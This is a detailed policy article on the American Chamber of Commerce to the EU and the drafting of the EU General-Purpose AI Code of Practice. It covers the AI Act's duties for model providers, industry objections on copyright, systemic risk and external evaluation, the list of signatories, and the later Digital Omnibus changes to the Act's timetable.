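# AmCham EU and the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

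## The Chamber, the AI Act and the Code before drafting began

The American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU) is a Brussels trade association that lobbies the EU's institutions for American companies active in Europe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Code covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can do many distinct tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Some makers of general-purpose models belong to AmCham EU.

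While independent experts drafted the Code, American business groups complained that it went further than the AI Act. To judge that complaint, readers need to know what the Act requires. They also need to distinguish AmCham EU from other bodies with nearly the same name to judge its part in the complaint.

### AmCham EU and its members

The Chamber grew out of a panel that the American chamber in Belgium formed in 1962, and it became an independent organisation in 2003 or 2004, according to AmCham EU's *About us*. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports a record 169 member companies at the end of 2025. Law firms and public affairs consultancies can join, as well as manufacturers and banks. The Chamber limits non-US corporations to 10% of its membership, according to its *Join us* page.

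AmCham EU's members have different interests in AI. The member list in its *Recommendations to the European Parliament 2024-2029*, accurate as of October 2024, includes Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed. The list also includes Disney, RELX and the publisher John Wiley & Sons, which own the kind of films, journals and books that model developers want for training. Most of the other members, such as Boeing, Pfizer and McDonald's, are more likely to buy AI than to build a large model. A Chamber paper on copyright and AI training would therefore have to suit both model developers and copyright owners, which may be a reason to expect general wording.

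Members write the Chamber's positions through committees, working groups and task forces. AmCham EU's *Annual report 2023* (2024) counts 127 committee meetings and 90 position papers in that year. AI falls to the Digital Economy Committee. AmCham EU's *Policy priorities 2025* groups AI with cybersecurity and cloud computing as one item on the committee's list, alongside privacy, networks, market access and international cooperation. The committee also meets officials. On 30 September 2025 its chair, Jeremy Rollison of Microsoft, moderated a discussion about simplifying EU digital law with Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department, according to AmCham EU's *News* page.

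Rollison had taken over from Jean-Marc Leclerc of IBM, a change AmCham EU announced on 17 February 2025 in its *Leadership update* (2025). An IBM executive therefore chaired the committee when the first two drafts of the Code came out, and a Microsoft executive chaired it when the third draft and the final text did. Both companies later signed the Code. These facts are weak evidence of what the Chamber thought, since a chair speaks for a committee and a signature commits only the company that signs. By November 2026 Marco Moragón of Workday was chair, according to an AmCham EU report on a meeting about data transfers.

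Two other American chambers made submissions on the Code that are easily misattributed to AmCham EU. One is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a separate body whose *International Policy* directory lists AmCham EU as a chamber with its own Brussels address. The two work together, for example on an annual report about the transatlantic economy, but the U.S. Chamber answered the Commission's consultation on the Code in its own name, in *FINAL USCC EU GPAI COP Comments* (Chorlins, 2024), posted on 19 September. The American Chamber of Commerce Ireland, which represents the Irish operations of US companies, had published its own answer, *Public Consultation* (2024), a day earlier. A company such as Google may well pay dues to more than one of these chambers, but their submissions are separate.

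### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The Act deals separately with AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, and the general-purpose models inside them. For models, it puts duties directly on the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market.

Article 53 places four main duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation about the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting rights reservations, which are statements by copyright holders that others may not copy their works for text and data mining. It must also publish a sufficiently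 detailed summary of the content it used for training. Providers of certain open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless their models carry systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). The provider must notify the Commission when a model has such capabilities, but may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk.

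Article 55 then adds duties for the providers of those models alone. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

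Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or who should run them, and Article 53 does not list the signals that count as a rights reservation. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in such detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is responsible for encouraging and overseeing these codes, which must cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

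### What a voluntary code can do

No company has to sign the Code. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes it as a non-binding document that guides providers on how to technically meet their obligations. Signatories can use the Code to prove compliance, and the European Commission, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they used other methods. The Act lets providers rely on a code this way only until formal European standards exist.

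A provider that does not sign the Code keeps all its duties under the Act and must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, so it must show the European Commission in its own way that it meets the duties in Article 53.

Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act's rules. Refusing to sign the Code is not a breach. But the Commission must take commitments made under a code into account when it sets the amount of a fine, so signing has some value even to a company that is later fined.

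This makes the Code less voluntary in practice than on paper. A company can reject it, but must then persuade the same regulator that approved the Code as adequate that it complies in another way. Marcelin and Apraxine explain that the Commission may also adopt an implementing act, a legal measure that national governments' representatives can block, to give the Code general validity across the EU.

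### Three meanings of "beyond the Act"

People who say that the Code exceeds the Act can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that the Code creates a duty that no article of the Act contains. For example, only one of the four duties in Article 53, the training summary, requires publication, so a measure obliging signatories to publish other documents would be new. Heiber and Torres (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, made this sort of complaint about the first draft, objecting to "extensive publication mandates" and to testing by the AI Office and unnamed third parties. Testing is a less clear case, because the Act already requires evaluation and a supporter of outside testers can present them as one way of doing it properly.

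Or they may mean that the Code reads an existing duty too strictly. For example, everyone agrees that Article 53 requires a policy to respect rights reservations. The dispute is over whether a developer's web crawler must obey only robots.txt, the file that lists where crawlers may not go on a website, or other machine-readable notices as well. Rights holders wanted strict technical measures and model providers wanted more freedom. Marcelin and Apraxine thought the law was uncertain enough that the Code could have incorporated either approach. If they are right, the text of the Act does not support a provider's claim that the stricter version is unlawful.

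The remaining complaint is about excessive detail, and comes from critics who accept a duty and its meaning but do not want the Code to prescribe how to meet it. The American Chamber of Commerce Ireland made this complaint about systemic risk, asking for clear objectives without specific technical methods, which "could soon become outdated". On copyright, its position was closer to the other two complaints, and it warned that the Code should not "enhance or contradict" existing law.

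Detail alone is poor evidence that the Code exceeds the Act. The third draft expanded Article 55 into 16 commitments on safety and security, but Article 56 exists to produce such expansions. A company that dislikes a method the Code prescribes can decline to sign and use its own. A strict reading of the Act is harder to avoid, because the AI Office may well apply it to companies that have not signed. A duty that the Code adds to the Act should not bind those companies at all, though this would be less certain if the Commission gave the Code general validity.

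The template for the training-data summary was never part of the Code, so objections to it, even sound ones, are not objections to the Code. The AI Office prepared the template separately, along with guidelines on who counts as a provider, as the Commission explained in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

### Who drafted the Code, and when

The Commission held a public consultation from the end of July 2024 to 18 September. On 30 September it launched the drafting with a first plenary, a large online meeting of the participants. The Commission had chosen independent experts to chair four working groups and write the drafts. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should manage it internally.

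The first draft followed on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the final text did not appear until 10 July. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessment of whether the Code was adequate.

Comments on the drafts came from those taking part in the process. The chairs invited plenary participants and observers to send written feedback on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by 28 November, two weeks after it came out. For the third draft they allowed 19 days. Participation was still broad. The European Commission counted nearly 1,400 participants in the first round, and by March 2025 it was describing working groups and workshops of around 1,000 stakeholders. Model providers also had dedicated workshops with the chairs, so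 Google or Microsoft could put its case directly and did not need a trade association to do so.

No record shows whether AmCham EU had a seat in the plenary. The Chamber did not mention the Code in its published review of 2025.

### What the Chamber had said before

AmCham EU's clearest statement on general-purpose AI predates both the Act and the Code. It is in *AI Act* (2022), a position paper dated 27 November 2022, three days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had not mentioned general-purpose AI. In May 2022 the French government, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed a text with rules on it, and several members of the European Parliament put forward similar amendments.

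The Chamber wanted all of that removed. It argued that general-purpose tools "are not AI systems per se" and become AI systems when a customer decides what to use them for. Since the Act sorted AI by the risk of its intended purpose, the Chamber thought the duties should fall on whoever chose that purpose. It objected that rules for the underlying tool would apply whether or not anyone used it for something risky, and would add cost "without addressing actual risks". The Chamber therefore asked Parliament and Council to go back to the Commission's original text.

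The argument has some merit, because the same model can draft a birthday card or screen job applicants, and only the second use is a natural target for a law about risky uses. But it fits poorly with the paper's principle for dividing obligations between providers and users, which was that each obligation should go to the actor able to fulfil it at that point in the product's life. A company that licenses a model cannot document how somebody else trained it. By the Chamber's own principle, then, some duties belong with the model's developer, and Article 53 contains duties of that kind. The systemic-risk rules are further from the Chamber's view because they depend on a model's capabilities, not its intended use.

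The legislators did not take the advice. The Act they adopted in 2024 puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, regardless of how customers use the model.

Two other passages of the paper resemble later arguments about the Code, but they concern high-risk AI systems, which are finished systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring. The Chamber found some requirements for these systems "overly prescriptive and detailed". It also opposed compulsory third-party assessment of them, arguing that it would slow products down and that assessors would struggle with so many kinds of AI. These passages suggest how the Chamber might have approached outside testing of models, but they are not a position on it.

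The Chamber's statements became vaguer after 2022. The EU institutions reached a political agreement on the Act, which covered general-purpose models, on 8 December 2023. AmCham EU's *Balancing the AI Act* (2023), published five days later in response, called the deal a critical milestone, noted that "key issues" remained for the technical meetings ahead, and asked legislators to keep innovation at the forefront. It did not name those issues or mention general-purpose models, so it does not show whether the Chamber had dropped its 2022 objection or just stopped repeating it.

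In the autumn of 2024, with work on the Code under way, the Chamber sent the newly elected Parliament its recommendations for the next five years. On the AI Act, it specifically requested guidelines to separate high-risk from low-risk products "as soon as possible". The digital chapters do not mention the Code.

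## Objections to the drafts on copyright and systemic risk

AmCham EU has no known comment on any of the three drafts of the Code, and there is no known position paper, news item, joint statement or press quotation from September 2024 to June 2025 in which it objects to a particular measure. It could still have commented without publishing anything, because participants sent feedback on the first draft through a form on a Commission platform and on the third through a survey.

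### What the Chamber published during the drafting

On 28 January 2025, between the second and third drafts of the Code, AmCham EU's *Industry calls for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) announced that the Chamber had joined other associations in opposing a proposed law on compensation for harm caused by AI. The Chamber was therefore willing to sign joint statements on AI in these months, but this one was about the directive rather than the Code.

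Two papers from the summer of 2025 come closer to discussing the Code. AmCham EU's *Public consultation on Apply AI Strategy* (2025), dated 4 June, warned that "poor implementation" of the AI Act could damage innovation. It asked the Commission to ensure that the Act did not duplicate the Copyright Directive, the 2019 EU law containing the rules on text and data mining. It also called for the "standards, guidance and tools" for complying with the Act to be clear and actionable. The Code is such a tool, but the paper never names it. The point about duplication is a complaint about the Act, since Article 53 itself refers to the Copyright Directive.

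The other paper, AmCham EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), appeared on 3 July, a week before the final Code. In the summary, the Chamber asks for a central role for the AI Office, so that secondary legislation is "in line with the text of the Act", and for consultations that leave enough time to respond. This is the closest the Chamber came to arguing that the Code exceeded the Act, but a voluntary code is not legislation, and the summary mentions neither the Code nor general-purpose models. The wording may allude to the dispute over the drafts, though it fits the Commission's guidelines and implementing acts at least as well.

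### The groups that objected openly

Other business groups were much more direct. In December 2024, Heiber and Torres, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called the first draft "deeply flawed" and said it would burden American companies disproportionately.

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned lobbying paper on the second draft, is more specific. It accuses the drafters of reviving ideas that legislators had "debated and rejected". The paper is in the German parliament's lobby register, and nothing in its text connects it to AmCham EU.

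European technology associations were milder about the third draft in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025). They called it "encouraging - but still insufficient" and objected mainly to its complexity and reporting obligations. They wanted it to stay aligned with the balance struck in the Act, but did not claim that particular duties in it lacked a legal basis. The copy on the Czech Confederation of Industry's website lists 15 signatories, including Germany's Bitkom, France's Numeum and Technology Ireland, but not AmCham EU. Agence Europe counted 12 in *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* (2025), so some may have joined later.

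In May ten associations made the overreach argument outright in *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025). They included the technology associations CCIA Europe, the Business Software Alliance and DOT Europe, but again not AmCham EU. They complained of requirements that were "unnecessarily complex, burdensome, and beyond the scope of the AI Act", such as compulsory third parties in risk assessments, complex notification and reporting, and some copyright measures. They specifically placed only the copyright measures outside the Act's scope. It is less clear how much they objected to the other examples as burdensome and how much as beyond the Act, which matters because a burdensome measure can still be a fair reading of the law.

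### Datasets obtained from third parties

Besides collecting training data themselves, AI developers license collections or download ones that others have scraped from the web. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* asked signatories to carry out reasonable copyright checks before they contracted with a data supplier. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asked them only to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler that gathered the material had obeyed robots.txt.

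The unsigned paper on the second draft had called the checks unclear and warned of "substantial liability risk". It proposed a standard of reasonable efforts, which the third draft contained. The worry is fair in practice, because the buyer of a large dataset often cannot find out how someone else's crawler collected the data several years earlier.

The objection is weaker as an argument about the Act. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and does not limit that policy to pages the provider crawled itself. Under the Copyright Directive, the exception for text and data mining covers only works to which the miner has lawful access and whose owners have not reserved their rights. A developer that copies a purchased dataset makes new copies, so it may need the exception as much as the scraper did. A policy that ignored purchased data would therefore be seriously incomplete.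 The Act does not specify how to question a supplier, but the duty fairly naturally implies some such check.

The chairs removed the measure anyway. The final copyright chapter has five measures, none specifically about third-party datasets. Signatories must still have a policy that complies with copyright law, but they have not committed to asking their suppliers any questions.

### Rights reservations beyond robots.txt

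A robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it, so it works well for a newspaper that controls its own pages. It is of little use to a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites, or to a musician whose song a fan has uploaded. These people would rather put their reservation of rights in the image or audio file, as metadata that is included in each copy.

All the drafts required crawlers to follow robots.txt. The third draft also required best efforts to identify and comply with other machine-readable protocols, if they came from a cross-industry standard or were state of the art and widely adopted by rightsholders. The unsigned paper had described the equivalent measure in the second draft as compliance with "unworkable third-party opt-outs".

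The text of the law favours a wider duty than obeying robots.txt alone. The Copyright Directive lets owners reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means", without naming a protocol, and Article 53 requires providers to identify reservations "including through state-of-the-art technologies". That phrase would be odd if legislators had meant only robots.txt, which dates from the 1990s. Developers have a stronger argument about feasibility, because a crawler cannot obey an unlimited number of private formats, including some it cannot recognise. This is a reason to limit which formats count, as the third draft tried to do, but it does not show that the Act covers only robots.txt.

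Rightsholders thought the draft gave them too little. Fortune (2025) reported on 28 March that they called it "yet another step away" from the Act's aim of giving authors and performers tools to enforce their rights. The law's wording largely supported their complaint, because a reservation can be valid under the Directive and still fail the draft's test if too few other owners use the same format.

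The final wording of July 2025 drops "best efforts" and commits signatories to comply with the other protocols. To qualify, a protocol must either have been adopted by international or European standards bodies, or be state of the art, technically workable, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed through discussions organised at EU level. NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission* (2025), from the network of European museum organisations, notes that the duty to respect alternative opt-outs therefore depends on future standards or agreement. The commitment became firmer, but its immediate scope remained small, and developers gained a say in which formats they would have to recognise.

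### Complaints from rightsholders

The drafts also required signatories to name a contact for rightsholders and let them submit complaints. Under the third draft, a company could refuse to act on complaints that were manifestly unfounded or excessive.

This measure has the weakest basis in the Act of the three copyright measures. Article 53 does not mention complaints. Article 89 gives companies that build on general-purpose models the right to complain to the AI Office about the models' providers. Nothing in the Act gives rightsholders, such as novelists or record labels, a procedure for complaining to the AI company itself. CCIA (2025) had fairly good grounds for objecting that complaint handling in the final Code fell outside the Act's remit.

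The Act does not require a complaints channel, and a provider outside the Code could reasonably meet Article 53 without one. A channel is still sensible because, as supporters can argue, a policy to identify and respect reservations needs some way of learning about mistakes.

The chairs kept the complaints measure, which is a modest addition to the Act's requirements. Signatories must accept adequately substantiated complaints electronically and handle them diligently and within a reasonable time. They may disregard a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or identical to one from the same rightsholder that they have already answered. The Code gives rightsholders no appeal if the company rejects a complaint, though they keep their ordinary right to sue.

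### The list of systemic risks

The main complaint about the risk list was that it had become too narrow. The first draft treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The third draft split the risks into two lists. Signatories always had to assess the four on the first list: offensive hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Risks to fundamental rights were on the second list, for "potential consideration".

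Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested to the Commission that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary" (Agence Europe, *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries former AI Act MEP negotiators*, 2025).

Article 3 of the Act partly supports the objection to making fundamental rights risks optional. It defines systemic risk to include large-scale negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But the risk must also be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most capable models, and a hiring tool can discriminate without any such capability. The drafters therefore have a reason to leave ordinary bias off the compulsory list, but not to make the entire category of fundamental rights optional.

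Industry was concerned about where a risk could be controlled, and the unsigned paper proposed limiting the list to risks that companies can reduce effectively in the model itself rather than in the product built on it. The Act contains no such limit. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use.

The final Code keeps the four compulsory risks but also requires signatories to look for others. They must consider possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and then decide which are systemic for their model. A provider may still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk, but it must now consider the question. This brings the Code closer to the Act's definition of systemic risk than the third draft was.

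### External evaluation

Industry made the overreach argument most forcefully against external evaluation, in which assessors independent of a model's provider test the model for risks. The Chamber's own objection to outside assessment, made in 2022, concerned only high-risk systems.

Suppose a company has trained a model above the Act's computing threshold and suspects the model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The article's wording alone would allow the company's own staff to do all of this work, if they did it well enough.

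Recital 114 is part of the Act's preamble, which helps to interpret the articles but cannot create duties by itself. It describes the required evaluations as including adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The word "or" supports the company's position because it presents outside testing as one of two options. But "as appropriate" suggests that the choice depends on the circumstances, and the AI Office could argue that internal testing is not enough when a biological weapon is a possibility.

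The Act's history gives the company's position some support. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 mentioned "the involvement of independent experts" as part of evaluating what it then called foundation models, but those words are not in Article 55. The omission shows that legislators knew of the idea and did not write it into the article. It does not show that they rejected compulsory outside testing, because even Parliament's text gave expert involvement only as an example of a suitable method.

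The third draft required much more. Before releasing the model, the company had to obtain an independent external assessment of its systemic risks, including model evaluations, unless it could deem the model sufficiently safe. After release, it had to help outsiders carry out more exploratory tests. In objecting to the second draft, the unsigned paper had argued that compulsory third-party risk assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks, and that "independent testing should be preferred". The paper does not explain how such testing differs from a third-party assessment, but the distinction is probably between a set of tests and an outsider's judgment on the company's entire handling of risk.

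People who wanted stronger rules also criticized the third draft. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* (2025), a paper for the Centre for European Policy think tank, Küsters found the role of external evaluations unclear.

In the final Code the compulsory part before release is narrower, covering evaluations of the model without a full outside risk assessment. The company must have qualified independent evaluators test for the biological risk, in addition to its own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies:

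- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose biological risk the company has good grounds to consider acceptable.
- The company cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

If a company uses either exception, it must justify this in its report to the AI Office. Evaluators must have suitable expertise and information security, which partly addresses the concern about trade secrets. The company must also give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, unless the model meets the same "similarly safe" test.

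The ten associations were right that the measure goes beyond what the Act expressly requires. The Act appears to let a company decide that its own experts are sufficient, and a signatory gives up that choice in most cases. The objection is weaker if the associations meant that the measure has no basis in the Act, since Article 55 already requires evaluation and the recital names external testing as a way of doing it.

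A company that stays outside the Code can test its model internally and argue that its methods are state of the art. But if most of its competitors use outside evaluators, "state of the art" may come to include outside evaluation, and the company could then have much the same duty under Article 55 as it would under the Code.

### Reports to the AI Office

The Act requires relatively few routine reports. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the authorities see the technical documentation, including evaluation results, only on request.

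The drafts replaced reporting "on request" with a standing obligation. The third draft required signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report describing the model's risks, tests and safeguards. Both the April and May statements included complaints about reporting. An earlier objection, in the unsigned paper, was that repeated reports and performance indicators would take essential staff away from safety work.

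The Model Report would clearly be a new duty under Articles 53 and 55 alone, but Article 56 instructs the AI Office to aim to ensure that participants in a code report regularly on how they carry out their commitments. It also expressly allows for performance indicators. Legislators thus expected participants to report more than non-participants. The associations could still object to the length or timing of the reports, but an objection to regular reporting itself would conflict with the Act.

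The final Code requires a company to submit its Model Report before placing the model on the market, as Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025) notes. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days after release if it supplies an interim report at once. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving these models "without undue delay", and the Code replaces that phrase with fixed deadlines for an initial report. These range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The drafters applied a scale similar to the one that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk systems.

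### The dispute over influence

Critics thought American companies had too much say in these changes. Fortune (2025) reported on 26 March that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the Commission would water it down under pressure from US technology companies and the Trump administration. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against business lobbying, made a similar charge. The Commission denied favouring anyone and described the third draft as a compromise.

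The changes only partly fit the critics' account. Model developers benefited when the chairs deleted the checks on third-party datasets and narrowed the outside assessment. But the chairs kept the complaints procedure, the Model Report and external evaluation, although industry groups had attacked all three, and they restored fundamental rights to the search for risks. Companies with privileged access evidently did not get everything they asked for, though they may have got more than they would have without that access.

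Nemitz and Oueslati accused a small number of companies, so none of this directly implicates AmCham EU. The Chamber appears to have been absent from the argument, perhaps because the members with most at stake could already speak to the drafters, and members that own copyrights would have disagreed with them about the copyright half.

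## The final Code and the calls for delay

AmCham EU is not known to have responded to the final Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, or to have advised its members to sign it. None of the news items it posted between mid-September and late October 2025 mentions the Code, including those about a visit to the European Parliament to discuss digital rules and the meeting with Roberto Viola.

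### Who signed

Most of the large American model developers signed the Code. The European Commission's list of signatories, as of September 2026, includes the AmCham EU members Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It also includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not known to be members, and ServiceNow and Writer, two American makers of business software. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

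Meta, an AmCham EU member, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Apple, another member, is also not on the list of signatories, though that alone does not show that it refused to sign.

*EU's new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard* (Gross, 2025) described American companies as split between support and criticism, and AmCham EU's own members were also divided. Advising companies to sign would have contradicted Meta, while advising them to refuse would have contradicted IBM and Microsoft, whose executives chaired AmCham EU's digital committee in 2025. This may explain why AmCham EU published nothing, although it has not given a reason.

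The Code's signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently. This is a practical benefit of signing that nobody could have been sure of in July 2025. A company that did not sign presumably has less influence over how the AI Office interprets the Code, even though those interpretations may affect what the Office expects of all companies.

### The delay the Chamber asked for

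In a paper on digital simplification dated 3 July 2025, AmCham EU asked for part of the AI Act to be postponed. It wanted the requirements for high-risk systems to apply only 12 months after the relevant harmonised standards were published. These are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards were late. A company selling software that sorts job applications might therefore have had to prove that its product was accurate enough before there was an agreed way to measure accuracy.

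The request had no end date. If the standards had slipped by another two years, the rules would have slipped with them.

Two other requests from the same weeks went further. On 6 June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly supported a Polish proposal to "stop the clock" on the Act, without limiting the pause to high-risk systems (Helzer and Torres, 2025). On 3 July, the date of AmCham EU's paper, 46 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025).

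AmCham EU is not known to have asked for any postponement of the general-purpose duties, which were due on 2 August 2025, though its reasoning could have supported one. The Chamber wanted the Act's timetable to follow "the actual availability of the necessary technical and legal guidance", and the Code, the main guidance for model providers, was by then two months late. But the paper listed requests for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Chamber did not expect from the Commission before late 2025, too late to stop duties that began in August. The lack of such a request in the paper is therefore only weak evidence that the Chamber accepted the August date.

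AmCham EU is also not known to have asked for more time to finish the Code. In the July paper, it complained that the Commission had allowed only four weeks for comments on its guidelines for general-purpose models, which are separate from the Code. The Chamber wanted earlier and longer consultations rather than a later text.

The Chamber is also not known to have sought a grace period for companies that signed. Caroli and Uuk thought the AI Office would be lenient with signatories anyway, treating them as acting in good faith and giving them time to implement the Code before it took any action.

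### Whether the rules were ready

Supporters of delay mainly argued that guidance had come too late for companies to use. Helzer and Torres complained that the AI Office was not yet fully operational and that the Code was overdue and legally unclear. In a 30 June letter quoted by Caroli and Uuk, 33 European startup founders and investors wrote that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form".

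The dates partly support this argument. The Code appeared 23 days before the duties began, and official confirmation that it was adequate came only the day before they did. In 23 days, a company could read the text and decide whether to sign, but it could hardly have arranged outside testing of a new model or rebuilt the way its crawler reads rights reservations.

Caroli and Uuk replied that the binding rules had been ready for a year. Neither was neutral, since Caroli had worked on AI policy for Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, had taken part in the drafting. They pointed out that companies had been able to read the duties in the Act since mid-2024. The strictest duties applied to a handful of companies, many of which had already published safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers,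 had acknowledged that the Code largely matched existing good practice. Caroli and Uuk also thought a delay would penalise companies that had prepared on time.

Caroli and Uuk's point about the Act's text is only partly convincing. Article 55 leaves the amount of testing open, so a developer that read it carefully in 2024 still had to guess what the regulator would accept. Their point about the timetable for enforcement is stronger. The Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, which gave them a year to discuss mistakes with the AI Office. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 had longer, because the Act gives them until August 2027 to comply.

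Makers of high-risk systems had no such year between the start of their duties and the first possible penalties, and they had no standards to follow. AmCham EU's narrower request was therefore better justified than the demands to pause everything, although a fixed date would have addressed the same concern without leaving the law's start date open.

On 9 July, 43 associations, including the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, urged the Commission in a letter not to delay or reopen the Act, Agence Europe reported.

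Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July that there would be no pause and no grace period for the AI Act. When the Code came out six days later, the Commission still showed no sign of postponing the Act, according to RegTech Analyst's *EU firms urged to follow AI code as fines loom* (2025). The general-purpose duties began on 2 August 2025 as planned.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

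The Commission changed its mind about the high-risk rules within five months. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, would start 12 months after. Even if the standards never came, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) discusses these dates.

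This was close to what AmCham EU had requested in July, but with a final deadline. In its reaction the next day, AmCham EU called the new high-risk timeline and the stronger role for the AI Office "tangible improvements". Its criticism concerned cybersecurity law, where it wanted more harmonisation. It did not mention the Code or the duties of model providers.

The Chamber supports a stronger AI Office, even though that office also enforces the rules on general-purpose models. AmCham EU had argued in July that businesses would face uncertainty if other Commission departments issued their own rules under the Act. An American company that sells across the EU may well prefer one well-informed regulator in Brussels to 27 national ones, even if that regulator can fine it.

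In *Reducing complexity in Europe's digital rulebook*, posted on 24 March 2026, AmCham EU supported moving compliance for high-risk AI to a fixed date, December 2027. It also wanted more time for "transparency obligations for all AI systems". These are the obligations in Article 50 of the Act, such as marking generated images so that software can recognise them as artificial. They concern AI systems and are separate from the Code's transparency chapter, which covers models.

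On 10 April AmCham EU and 14 other associations, among them CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and the Business Software Alliance, issued the *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Chamber announced its signature three days later in AmCham EU's *Industry calls for ambitious and simplified implementation of the AI Act* (2026). By then Parliament and the member states had both dropped the link to standards in favour of fixed deadlines for high-risk systems, and the associations welcomed this. They also made several requests:

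- a 12-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content, which would also cover systems that reached the market after 2 August 2026;
- no duty to register systems in the EU database if their providers had concluded that they were not high-risk;
- a change to how the Act treats products that already have their own safety laws, so that AI requirements would reach them through those laws instead of directly.

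The statement contains no request to delay the duties of general-purpose model providers. One of its signatories, the German internet industry association eco (2026), had asked in a paper of 2 March for transitional periods to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The other signatories may have disagreed, or may have thought the request futile so long after the duties had begun.

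The Council gave its final approval to the timetable changes on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
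| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Labelling by generative AI systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

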